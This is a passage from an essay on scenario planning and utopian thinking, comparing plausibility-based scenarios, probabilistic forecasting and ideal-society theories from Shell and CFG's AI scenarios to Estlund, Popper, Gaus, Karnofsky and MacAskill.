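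Shell's planners had a theoretical reason for leaving out probabilities, which add up to 100 percent only if the list of outcomes is complete. Suppose a planner gives three stories about a city's transport chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a colleague then thinks of a fourth, in which cheap self-driving taxis replace private cars. The planner now has to lower the first three numbers, although nobody has learned anything new about those stories. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* offers an alternative from the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised someone would be if an outcome occurred. A planner who would be unsurprised by any of the three stories can add a fourth without changing those judgments.

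The argument for probabilities is that people use them anyway. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess, which is why the planners cut the number to two. A manager who has to act also takes a position on the odds, even without stating it. Here is an invented choice about a refinery, in millions of dollars:

| Choice | If demand grows | If demand falls |
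|---|---|---|
| Build it all now | gain 100 | lose 60 |
| Build it in stages | gain 40 | lose 10 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

Building everything gives the best average result if the chance of growth is above about 45 percent, and not building is best if it is below 20 percent. In between, the manager should build in stages. Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend staged plans for companies that face several plausible futures. The table shows that with such a plan, a manager needs a rough estimate of the probability to act sensibly, but not a precise one.

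*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) calls some of the field's long-standing distinctions "infertile" and aims to dissolve them, though its findings are tentative. Shell's practice supports a less strict distinction between plausibility and probability, since its planners used a 30 percent estimate to show that the three-miracles story was implausible.

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, also starts from what the world will do, but wants predictions stated as numbers. He spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts and found that the average expert did little better than chance. In later forecasting tournaments, some volunteers did consistently well, and Tetlock could identify them because he scored their forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if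 not), so lower is better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If eight in ten of these events happen, the average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. If only five in ten happen, the average is 0.34, which is worse. The large study by Friedman and colleagues, which used forecasts from such a tournament, found that rounding skilled forecasters' numbers into broad categories such as "likely" made them less accurate.

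The record of 1973 supports Tetlock's case. If Shell's planners had written down a probability that oil would rise above $10 a barrel, nobody would now need to argue over what they foresaw. Nobody can score a story for accuracy, so its author never has to learn from a bad score. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that stories can inflate people's probability estimates.

Scoring works less well for distant forecasts. A forecaster who gives the car-free city a 5 percent chance by 2050 will wait more than twenty years for a single result, which will be almost no evidence of whether 5 percent was right. Wack's warning also applies, because a good record in calm years may not carry over to a year of major change. A writer can get some of the benefit of both methods by writing the story first and then drawing short-term questions from it, such as whether the council will issue fewer parking permits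 in 2029 than in 2028. Schoemaker and Phadnis similarly advise companies to watch for early signs of each scenario.

### Five futures for AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, applied the plausibility-first approach to AI in 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios, from a stall in progress to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. CFG chose them for plausibility and diversity. They differ on whether AI research becomes automated and speeds up, and on whether one dominant developer or several competitors control the most advanced systems. Each has two endings. The scenarios are meant to let officials test policies against all five and keep those that hold up.

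CFG's team chose its scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape AI's future and cutting them to nine that were as independent as possible, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and asked outside experts for criticism. They also exchanged ideas with other groups writing AI scenarios, including the one behind *AI 2027*, a single detailed timeline.

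Each judgment about plausibility eliminates many futures. The team thought that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up AI research at least threefold. Ruling out an all-out race without that speedup removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. CFG acknowledges that such judgments vary from person to person, which is why it wanted outside experts.

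In the scenario called "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress levels off by late 2026. By then, AI was actually improving faster than ever and companies were spending more on it than ever. CFG never predicted a plateau, and a policymaker in early 2025 had good reason to prepare for one, so this doesn't show that CFG made a mistake. But CFG gave the scenario no probability, so nobody can tell whether its team thought a plateau was nearly as likely as not or a remote possibility worth covering. Yet CFG did make judgments of likelihood, including the key takeaway that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

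### Does plausibility make the default look like fate?

A writer who starts from what is plausible may end up describing where things are already heading, and readers may take the description for fate. Wack's word "predetermined" encourages that reading. Policymakers can also prepare for either ending of "Plateau" but can't choose between them, because the endings depend on whether a company's bet on one enormous training run succeeds. A disappointing run leads to a calm period of cheap and useful AI, while a successful one eventually leads to a wave of automated cyberattacks.

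Planners can also leave out the future that turns out to matter most, even when every scenario they write is plausible. CFG dropped futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is reasonable for a warning, but a reader who wanted to bring about that good outcome would not find it among the five scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, finds almost no mention before the late 1980s of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels.

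*Ghost in a Shell* goes further and argues that Shell used scenarios to influence other people's expectations. Its planners repeatedly contrasted a prosperous world open to multinational companies with a divided one of shortages and government control. An official who accepted these as the only plausible worlds would have had little reason to consider a third. It is unclear how well this worked. Shell's planners briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries before the 1973 crisis, but Wack concluded that those governments would react only after it had happened.

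Defenders reply that a plausible set of futures can widen a reader's choices. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes a passage in which Wack says scenarios are meant to protect against risk and, more importantly in the long run, to discover options that a company did not know it had.

The best example is South Africa in the 1980s. After leaving Shell, Wack advised the mining company Anglo American and warned that the country's cheap gold depended on people working in terrible conditions for very low pay, and that this would not last. Clem Sunter, an executive at the company, developed two scenarios for the country. On the "low road", white South Africans fought to keep apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white rule. On the "high road", they accepted a multiracial society and pursued economic growth for everyone. Sunter's 1987 book became a bestseller,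 and strategy+business reports that it is credited with helping white readers see the value of a peaceful transition. Nobody has separated its effect from those of sanctions, protest and negotiation. But Sunter described two futures the country could actually reach, and his readers could help choose between them.

The value of plausibility-first writing therefore depends on what its readers control. Shell couldn't set Saudi Arabia's oil policy, so it was right to treat that policy as a fact to prepare for. A company deciding whether to open a tram factory near the car-free city can treat the 60 percent chance that the city's parking policy survives an election the same way. For the city's voters, that number is partly an estimate of what they will do. A writer who presents it to them as fixed hides the fact that they could change it.

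## The case for not letting plausibility limit the vision

Experts judge whether a future is plausible mostly by how people behave now, but that behaviour depends on the institutions around them. In *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, the British sociologist Ruth Levitas (2017) points out that if a government destroys public transport, people will use their cars more. An economist who then finds everyone driving could easily conclude that the residents would never accept a car-free city, even though they drive because of the transport system that a car-free vision calls into question. If the writer trims the vision to what the economist finds credible, it will keep the cars and no longer show readers what is wrong with their city.

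Rousseau made the same complaint in 1762 about critics who kept telling him to propose what can be done, which he took to mean proposing what people already do. The Australian novelist Jennifer Mills argues in *Against realism* (2018) that voters who are told every cut and compromise is the realistic choice also start to ask for less and stop believing they can change anything.

Readers can even learn from a demand because it is implausible. The American critic Fredric Jameson's example in *The Politics of Utopia* is the demand for full employment. He argues that capitalism needs a pool of unemployed people to function and avoid inflation. Full employment would therefore transform the system, but the system would already have to be different for full employment to be possible. A writer who drops the demand as implausible also leaves out the discovery that the present economy depends on some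 people having no work.

Someone who puts plausibility first can reply that a competent economist would ask how residents would behave if the trams came back, much as Wack's planners worked out what each oil producer would want. This reply works when one institution changes at a time. But a vision that changes housing, work and transport together describes people nobody has observed, so the economist has to rely on present behavior or guesswork. The economist's doubts and the writer's confidence are then equally weak evidence about whether the vision is plausible.

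The Crooked Timber blog post *utopophobia and other freedom beefs* (2009) argues that even impossible ideals are valuable as a correction for bias, since people who stick to practical proposals tend to concede too much. The correction helps only if those people err mostly by conceding too much, which depends on how often informed people have wrongly declared a goal impossible.

### What people will not do and what they cannot do

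The philosopher David Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, defends ideals against one common objection, that people will never behave as the ideal requires. His reply is "I never said they would." The argument behind it has four steps:

1. If people are unable to do something, justice does not require it of them. Estlund has doubts about this principle, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can", but he grants it to his opponents.
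2. People can be very unlikely to do something that they are able to do.
3. So the fact that people will almost certainly never meet a standard doesn't show that they are unable to meet it, and "ought implies can" gives no reason to reject the standard.
4. Low likelihood gives no other reason to reject it either.

If all four steps hold, a theory of justice could be true even though no society will ever satisfy it.

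Estlund supports the distinction in step 2 with an example about himself. He almost certainly won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it, and being unlikely to do it doesn't make it any harder. For step 4, he uses an example from private morality. Probably nobody avoids every lie they ought not to tell, but we don't conclude that those lies are permissible. In his view, adopting an easier standard because people are more likely to meet it is not moral reasoning at all.

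The difference between "will not" and "cannot" is clear for one person and one act, but harder to apply to a whole society. Each resident of the car-free city may be able to take the tram tomorrow, but if the trams have room for 50,000 more passengers and 300,000 turn up, they cannot all ride. Estlund allows for acts that only a group can perform, such as singing a chord. He also separates what people can do from what anyone can get them to do. Parents may be unable to get their teenage son to school on time, but he could easily get there, so the school's rule still applies to him. Similarly, everybody could stop hiring relatives even though no official could make them all do so. For Estlund, whether something is unlikely because people are unable to do it is an empirical question in each case. So a writer who stops worrying about plausibility still needs to check what people are able to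 do, including whether the trams can carry them all.

Rawls wanted theories to take people as they are, and a critic might add that a certain amount of selfishness is part of human nature. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) answers with the example of Messy Bill, who dumps his garbage because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the curb. Few people would excuse Bill, and his excuse would be no better if every human being shared it. On this view, a city whose residents gave up their cars out of pure goodwill could still be a correct standard for judging real residents, even though it would fail Rawls's test. Estlund's argument removes only one objection to that standard, though, and someone would still have to show that people ought to give up their cars.

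Estlund's example depends on the stipulation that Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness. A reader who suspects that a motive shared by all humans is more like a compulsion than laziness can accept his verdict on Bill but reject his verdict on everyone in the line.

The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord dispute step 4. They hold that what people might willingly do is one of the facts that give justice its point. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) argues that if justice is only whatever is best given how people will in fact behave, then a society full of vicious and incurable racism would have simply just institutions, provided they were the ones best suited to coping with that racism. Most people would find that hard to accept, and it is the most persuasive reason Estlund gives for keeping a standard of justice that ignores how likely people are to meet it.

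Estlund's claim applies to standards, not plans. He accepts that likelihood matters when people choose a goal to work for, and warns that pursuing what will never happen can be wasteful or even disastrous. So the residents' group still needs to estimate its chances when deciding how to spend its year. Estlund calls theory "aspirational" when it states what people ought to do regardless of whether they will, and "concessive" when it takes their expected failings as given. He thinks we need both, so a writer who follows him should make clear which kind a text offers.

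### Utopia as a method

A standard of justice is abstract, and readers may need to picture daily life under it before they know whether they want it. Levitas therefore treats utopia as a method for thinking about whole societies, which she calls the Imaginary Reconstitution of Society. It combines three kinds of work:

- **Archaeological.** The critic digs out the ideal society that people take for granted when they support a policy. Levitas finds one in the hopes of Brexit voters, which included a properly funded health service.
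- **Ontological.** Every utopia contains some idea of what human beings are and what makes them happy, and the critic brings it into the open.
- **Architectural.** The writer designs an alternative society in which work, education, government and the natural environment fit together as one system.

Levitas's own design starts from care. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of growth, rises when a company sells cigarettes and again when a hospital treats the smokers, but it leaves out the work of a daughter who looks after her father at home. Levitas thinks people thrive on relationships and creative work more than on output. She would count unpaid care as work and give everyone a basic income, so nobody has to take a bad job to survive. She leaves open how high that income should be and how it should vary between countries, because she offers the design as a hypothesis for others to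 criticize.

Imagining such a society gives readers what Levitas calls "double vision". They can look ahead to the future, and also look back from it at the present, where it would seem odd that the daughter's work once counted for nothing. They can do this whether or not they think the society will ever exist.

However, the present limits what even a writer who ignores plausibility can imagine. More's ideal island had slaves. Levitas concedes this and notes that Marx avoided describing the future partly because nobody can predict what later generations will need. Velcro City's *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, a set of notes on her 2013 book *Utopia as Method*, quotes her claim that utopian thinking is "less constrained by what now seems immediately possible". This modest advantage depends on readers who look for what the writer missed. Levitas expects every utopia to fail somewhere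 and considers this a strength of the method.

Karl Popper and others feared that people who try to carry out a utopia end up using violence. In the lecture *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, Levitas (2007) traces the danger mainly to treating utopia as a goal. In *The Domestication of Utopia and the Climate Crisis*, Darren Webb (2020) thinks utopian scholars have given up too much to avoid this danger. He argues that after 1989 they redefined utopia as partial, provisional and open-ended to escape its association with totalitarianism, and that modest reforms now pass as utopian. He cites the books of Wright's Real Utopias Project as evidence, though he credits Levitas with warning against the trend. Webb wants a program for replacing capitalism with communism.

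Both sides have a point. People who only use a vision to help them think can safely ignore how likely it is to come true, but they pose little threat to the powerful. Anyone who means to carry it out, as Webb does, has to consider how likely they are to succeed and what happens if they fail.

### Utopias as thought experiments

Kim Stanley Robinson, an American science fiction writer, describes in The Nation's *The Novel Solutions of Utopian Fiction* how a novelist can test a utopia. The novelist proposes a better system, lives in it for a while through the characters, notices what goes wrong, and changes the system to see if that helps. Robinson's model is Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), in which exiles have built a new society on a moon and must protect it from the planet they left and from corruption at home. Le Guin solved an old problem of the genre, that a society where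 everything works gives a novel no plot.

In a novel about the car-free city, the main character could be a nurse who finishes her shift after the last bus has gone. The novelist gives her a night tram, then has to explain who drives it at three in the morning and what the driver's children do meanwhile. Each answer helps readers decide whether they would want to live there and whether the city would keep working, which are Wright's tests of desirability and viability. Neither test requires showing how to get there from the present. But the novelist decides whether each solution works, so the novel is a weaker experiment than a real trial of night trams, which could fail for a reason nobody had thought of.

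Robinson criticizes his own genre for not showing how a society could become a utopia. More's founders dug a great trench to turn their peninsula into an island, and Le Guin's settlers began again on a moon, but real societies never get to start from scratch. Marx and Engels objected that such fantasies distracted people from politics, which Robinson calls a legitimate complaint. He answers that readers who have glimpsed a better society can look for actions toward it that are available in their own time. His novel *New York 2140* also shows how change could happen. Residents of a half-drowned city withhold their rent and debt payments together, the banks collapse, and the government nationalizes them instead of bailing them out.

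In *Dystopias Now*, Robinson (2018) answers critics who call a better world implausible by arguing that the limit worth respecting is physical. He says the planet's energy and existing technology are enough to provide food, housing, education and health care for eight billion people while protecting other species. He calls the remaining obstacles "just complications". In terms of the futures cone, he thinks a vision must be possible but need not be plausible. That is a reasonable limit for deciding what to want, but the complications include opposition from everyone who would lose money or power, and they are the main reason informed people doubt the change will happen.

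### The imagination gap

If worries about plausibility were all that kept people from picturing a much better society, they should be able to picture one when told to ignore likelihood. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a negative and a positive long-term future involving AI and robots, whether or not it was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected.

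The students had stories ready for the negative future. They described wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third sometimes simply named a film and assumed the interviewer would know the rest, as when one answered "Like the Matrix!" Another said *Terminator* had influenced him, although he had never seen it. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, but only 15 said they liked it.

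The students' positive futures were mostly short and vague, or close to the present. They mentioned better health care and education, smart homes, and robots that wash the dishes. The most common theme by far was that life would be easier. They rarely referred to hopeful science fiction, and more than half said the negative future was easier to talk about. Few expected the disasters to happen as the films show them, so belief in the negative stories does not fully explain the difference. Vicsek and Pinter call it an "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories to draw on.

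That explanation is plausible but unproven, because almost all the students knew the same films and the researchers had no comparison group of people who didn't. Disaster may simply be easier to describe, as Kelly argued. One student similarly said that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. The sample was also small and drawn from one city. The second group relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI, but the good futures they based on it were often not very different from today.

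Most of these students imagined little more than a convenient version of the present, even when their visions didn't have to be plausible. This supports writers who put ambition first, because readers who can't imagine a better society need someone to describe one. It also suggests that permission to be implausible isn't enough to produce ambitious visions. Vicsek and Pinter want positive visions that are both credible and ambitious, and they recommend that people work together to develop them through backcasting.

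### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Readers who like a vision may start with the parts they can achieve, and this can backfire. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best. They proved that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the ideal result, meeting the remaining conditions is generally no longer the best policy. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, explains the idea with a chocolate cake. A cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate should make something else or go to a bakery rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

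Here are invented scores for how well life goes in four versions of the car-free city:

| | Trams | No trams |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars banned | 100 | 20 |
| Private cars allowed | 60 | 50 |

Today's city has cars and no trams, and scores 50. Suppose parliament permanently refuses to pay for trams. If the council still banned cars, the city would meet one of the ideal's conditions instead of none, but its score would fall to 20 because many people could no longer get to work.

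Lancaster's own example had three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a monopoly whose price the government set. In an ideal market, each price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, so the government might set its price that way. Suppose a ferry and a tram each cost $2 per passenger to run, and the ferry's owner charges $4. If the tram fare is $2, a passenger for whom the ferry is worth a dollar more than the tram still takes the tram, even though the ferry could carry her for the same cost. If the tram fare is $3.50, she takes the ferry. A higher fare also discourages some people from traveling at all, so the best fare is above cost, as Lancaster found, but below $4.

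The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to limit the problem by arguing that when governments can achieve neither the ideal nor the true second best, they should under quite general conditions follow the ideal rules one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this because the effect of any policy change varies with its context. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, had already criticized general rules for improving efficiency piece by piece. A writer can't avoid the problem by sticking to broad principles either, since *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it from policies to the abstract principles behind them. The theory of second best also weakens Wright's reason for preferring a basic income to food stamps, because a reform can bring a society closer to a better one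 and still leave people worse off.

Estlund himself cites Lipsey and Lancaster and accepts that copying part of an ideal can do harm. For example, people in a nearly perfect society might do without some ways of claiming compensation for injustice, because such claims can encourage selfish thinking. But abolishing those ways of claiming compensation could be a disaster in a society where people often wrong each other.

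He answers that an ideal is for judging, and he illustrates this with two doctors. A patient will die unless one of them operates and the other stitches the wound, but both go golfing. The surgeon is right not to cut when nobody will stitch, because an open wound would make the death agonizing. Something has still gone badly wrong, and we recognize it by comparing what happened with what the two should have done together. In the same way, we can use the score of 100 in the table to see what the city loses by parliament's refusal, and the scores of 50 and 20 to see that the council shouldn't ban cars.

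The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the achievable state closest to the ideal may be the best one after all, if people measure closeness only in things that are good in themselves and more of each is always better. Clean air is good in itself, unlike a car ban, and the freedom to visit a friend may be too. A city that bans cars but has no trams gains clean air and loses that freedom. To say whether that city is closer to the ideal, people must decide how much each good matters. They are then comparing achievable cities directly, which Amartya Sen thinks they can do without an ideal.

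Estlund also argues that an ideal can matter even if it gives no practical guidance. He compares it to higher mathematics, which people value without expecting to use it, and says that a person who cares about justice needs to understand what it is. But many writers of utopias want their readers to act, so they should say which parts of the vision work only together. For example, a reader who admires the car-free city needs to know that the trams must be running before cars are banned.

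## The case against describing an ideal future at all

Anyone who describes an ideal society has to guess what would suit people who haven't been born, living under institutions that nobody has tried. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society would look like once people share it with trillions of AI systems. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research institute where he works, he adds that every generation has been confident about the perfect society, and wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. Thomas More's ideal island, an early example, had slaves.

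People also disagree about what an ideal society would be, and some who were sure of their ideal have used it to excuse great harm. Critics of utopian writing conclude that authors should not describe an ideal society, and should instead work on present wrongs or on making sure that later generations can still choose.

### Popper on blueprints and violence

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known version of this case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and condensed it in a 1947 lecture, *Utopia and Violence*. Popper thinks many sensible people accept the following argument. An action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to reach some goal. Political action is therefore rational only if people first decide on their ultimate goal, which requires a fairly detailed blueprint of the ideal society and of the path to it. Popper calls this view utopianism and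 argues that it leads to violence.

His main premise is that people can't use science to choose between ends. Engineers can measure which tram carries more passengers, but they can't measure whether quiet streets matter more than the freedom to drive. Disagreements about the ideal society therefore resemble religious ones, and argument can't always settle them. People who think every political action must serve one ideal then have to win over their rivals or crush them.

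Rebuilding a society takes a long time, and people's ideas are likely to change in that time. If the goal changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one. The planners can prevent this only by suppressing criticism. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes Popper's claim in the book that carrying out a blueprint for a whole society demands "a strong centralized rule of a few".

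In the car-free city, the parking policy has less than a 5 percent chance of surviving six elections. It would be much more likely to survive without those votes, so a supporter who is certain about the goal may be tempted to keep people from voting on it.

Popper recommended working to eliminate "concrete evils", such as poverty, illiteracy and epidemics, by direct means, an approach he called piecemeal engineering. He thought people could agree on the worst evils much more easily than on an ideal, because victims can describe what they suffer, while an ideal exists only in dreams. Piecemeal engineering has modern defenders, including the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, who argues for trial and error.

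He also refused to justify one generation's misery by the happiness of later ones, however happy or numerous they would be. If that were justified, he argued, each later generation would also have to suffer for the one after it. His position rules out the multiplication that makes distant goals look worthwhile, at least when pursuing them would make people living now miserable. A city worth a million points in 2050 would not justify leaving today's patients without a way to reach the hospital.

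### Which visions does Popper's argument rule out?

Popper did not object to all ideals. He pointed out that some states had suppressed crime without tyranny, which people had once called impossible. He saw no reason why an international court and police force couldn't restrain aggressive nations, a very ambitious hope in 1947. He also wanted everybody to have a minimum income, which he would have defended as a cure for poverty. Wright might have supported the same policy as part of a different society.

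Popper's argument applies to people who settle on one ideal for the whole society, judge every action by it and refuse to change it. Levitas offers her utopia as a hypothesis for others to criticize, so it is open to change, and Estlund's ideals are standards for judging, so they needn't direct action. Popper would still warn anyone who acts on a revisable vision that changing it midway may leave them going in circles. How much this matters depends on whether the early steps are worth having by themselves. If a council builds trams and residents later decide to keep their cars, the trams remain useful. But if it demolishes a hospital car park first and the trams never come, patients lose their parking and get no replacement.

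Marx's example suggests that certainty about the future is more dangerous than describing it, since readers can at least find mistakes in a description. Marx mostly declined to describe communist society, but Popper still counted him as a utopian engineer. According to *The Politics of Democracy*, Marx discouraged research into how the new institutions would work because he believed history would create them. His followers therefore had a goal they considered settled and few details that a critic could test.

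Popper preferred to focus on concrete evils, but people may not notice an evil that everyone takes for granted. Few people find it strange that economic statistics ignore Levitas's unpaid carer until they picture a society that counts her work. Concrete evils also don't always produce the agreement Popper expected, since residents who agree that a road death is an evil may disagree bitterly about whether to ban cars.

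Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that utopias pose a special danger. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he notes that people also hold strong views about what should be legal today, and that many of them are happy to let the ends justify the means. Popper could answer that utopians need to keep power for much longer than people who want to change today's laws. That is a good answer when a utopian program would take decades to carry out, but a poor one when the utopia appears in an essay or novel, because writing one doesn't require power.

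### Choosing without knowing the best

If writers stop describing ideals, readers need another way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and Nobel laureate, thinks they can already do this by comparing achievable societies with one another. He proposed a theory based on such comparisons in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), a talk about his book of that name. As openDemocracy explains his reasoning, a person can tell whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. Knowing the best option doesn't rank the others either. Someone can consider the Mona Lisa the perfect painting and still not know whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh.

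Residents can decide that a night bus would do more good than a wider road without any view on whether the perfect city has cars. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) grants that people need only such comparisons to make good social choices.

Sen's comparisons are enough for one decision, but a society makes a long series of them, and each changes which options come next. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, describes how philosophers since Sen have come to picture this as a landscape, in which height stands for justice. Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, turned the picture into a formal model in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Gaus (2018), replying to critics of the book, gives an example in which today's society scores 50 and the ideal 100. His numbers also fit a simplified car-free city, where residents can move only one row at a time:

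| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Wider roads and bigger car parks | 60 |
| Today's city | 50 |
| Less parking and half-built trams | 40 |
| Several later stages | unknown |
| Car-free city with finished trams | 100 |

If residents always choose the better neighboring arrangement, they will widen the roads and reach a score of 60. If every further change from there makes things slightly worse, they will stop at 60, even though each of their comparisons was correct. If they head for the car-free city instead, life gets worse first. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

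His own example shows why justice can dip on the way to the ideal. A society runs each of four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) by market, by officials or by vote, which gives 81 possible combinations. Today officials decide on public goods such as roads, and markets do everything else. In the ideal, voters decide on public goods, incomes and jobs, and markets supply private goods. Putting public goods to a vote is a step towards that ideal. But if markets still set incomes, rich people may dominate the vote, and the society's justice score may fall from 50 to 40. Letting officials set incomes would be a step away from the ideal, but might raise the score to 60 by spreading money more evenly.

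The dip exists because the areas affect one another. If each of the three changes added its own share of the missing 50 points regardless of the others, every step towards the ideal would be an improvement and the choice would never arise. In Gaus's model, the choice becomes almost certain to arise as the number of areas and the interaction between them increase. He supports the assumption of interaction with the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule of an institution can lead to a very different outcome. The model doesn't show how deep the dips are in real societies.

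Whether to accept a dip depends on the chance of getting through it. Suppose that residents who set out for the car-free city either reach 100 or get stuck at 40. On average they do better than the safe 60 only if their chance of success is above one in three, and it must be higher still to make up for the years they spend at 40. Gaus thinks that nobody can estimate that chance well, because social scientists understand societies like ours and the ideal is the society least like ours. The ideal's score of 100 is just as doubtful. He expects that people who got closer to their ideal would almost certainly reassess it, and might find that they had already passed it.

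Gaus's argument therefore implies that people who only compare the next options may stop too low, and that those who aim for a distant ideal are relying on a score they can't check. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, takes Gaus's practical advice to be that a society should probably climb the mountain it is already on. But *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) reports his view that people who all think alike can see very few alternatives, while a diverse society sees more but disagrees about what to look for. This seems a good reason for many people to describe different societies, as long as nobody treats one of them as the destination.

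### Why readers dislike the utopias they are offered

Even harmless utopias tend to put readers off. Karnofsky collected descriptions of utopias from existing writings, added some of his own and surveyed several hundred people on how appealing they found them. No description averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

The winning text was about freedom. In it, people may do whatever they want unless they interfere with someone else's life, and technology lets everyone afford everything. A version centered on government did very badly, although most respondents identified with the political left. The survey is weak evidence about which institutions people want, because the winning text also describes everyone as happy and fulfilled, and respondents may have been rating the happiness. A score below 4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate an honest description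 of life today.

Karnofsky's explanation is that utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each of these sounds like an improvement, but together they made Karnofsky imagine fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

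- **Dull.** People get much of the meaning in their lives from struggling with problems and from the friendships they form while doing so, and a utopia has removed the problems.
- **Homogeneous.** A writer who describes daily life has to pick particular activities. Most readers would not choose them, so the society seems to impose them.
- **Alien.** People value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and they notice when these are missing.

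A writer can avoid the last two by describing only a framework, as the American philosopher Robert Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His framework lets people form their own communities and leave any they dislike. But readers can't picture a framework, so it doesn't move them much. Karnofsky thinks writers face a real dilemma here, though he attributes it to the difficulty of describing a much better world and doesn't conclude that such a world is impossible. He suspects that most people a thousand years ago would have considered our world a horrible dystopia if someone had described it to them.

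Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, goes further in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), where he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He argues that a good future should shock us in the same way because it is better. So a utopia that comforts today's readers is probably inaccurate, and an accurate one would scare them away.

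Yudkowsky tried to write a better world in which he himself would feel out of place, adding any defensible idea that offended him. This world has no textbooks, and discussing science in public is considered rude for the same reason that revealing the ending of a film is. He found this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look safe, and began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks was a good idea. This made him suspect that it is better not to imagine one's ideal future in much detail. He also warns against treating shock as a sign of truth, since the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse.

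He was the only subject of his experiment, which shows how a detailed vision can win over the person who invents it. Avoiding such visions also carries a risk. *Fun Theory*, an introduction to the same series of essays, warns that if nobody can imagine a future where anyone would want to live, people may lose the motivation to work for it.

### Protopia

Kelly's protopia, in which the world gets 1 or 2 percent better each year, is one substitute for an ideal. Popper wanted to get rid of the worst problems, whereas Kelly expects every solution to create new ones, as ships made shipwrecks possible and cheap food led to obesity. Kelly thinks progress consists mainly of people having more choices. Three centuries ago, most people could be farmers or farmers' wives, and perhaps blacksmiths or bakers. A society might be 49 percent awful and still be improving, though people would see the improvement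 only in retrospect.

Protopia is a direction, so nobody has to agree on where it ends. It still requires people to envision a future, though one closer to the present and more modest than a utopia. When Kelly introduced the word in 2011, he hoped that people would again produce plausible visions of a desirable future, only slightly better than today. He later called reaching protopia "primarily a labor of imagination".

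Small steps can also leave a society stuck, like the residents who stop at 60. Kelly's advice to increase people's options would help them a little, because if widening the roads meant selling the land where trams could run, a follower of Kelly would count the loss of that option against it. But noticing that loss requires looking beyond next year's improvement, as does guarding against catastrophe, which Kelly says could interrupt the compounding and set civilization back ages.

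### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks that solving one urgent problem at a time is not enough when many arrive at once, as he expects with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain). Governments would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for security and better decisions. Each option solves an urgent problem, so governments couldn't choose between them on urgency alone.

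MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society has a good chance of reaching one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet describe that future. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep many careers open. MacAskill suggests that a society can likewise seek things that would be useful for almost any goal, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also preserve a wide range of possible futures, encourage people to reflect on their values and arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

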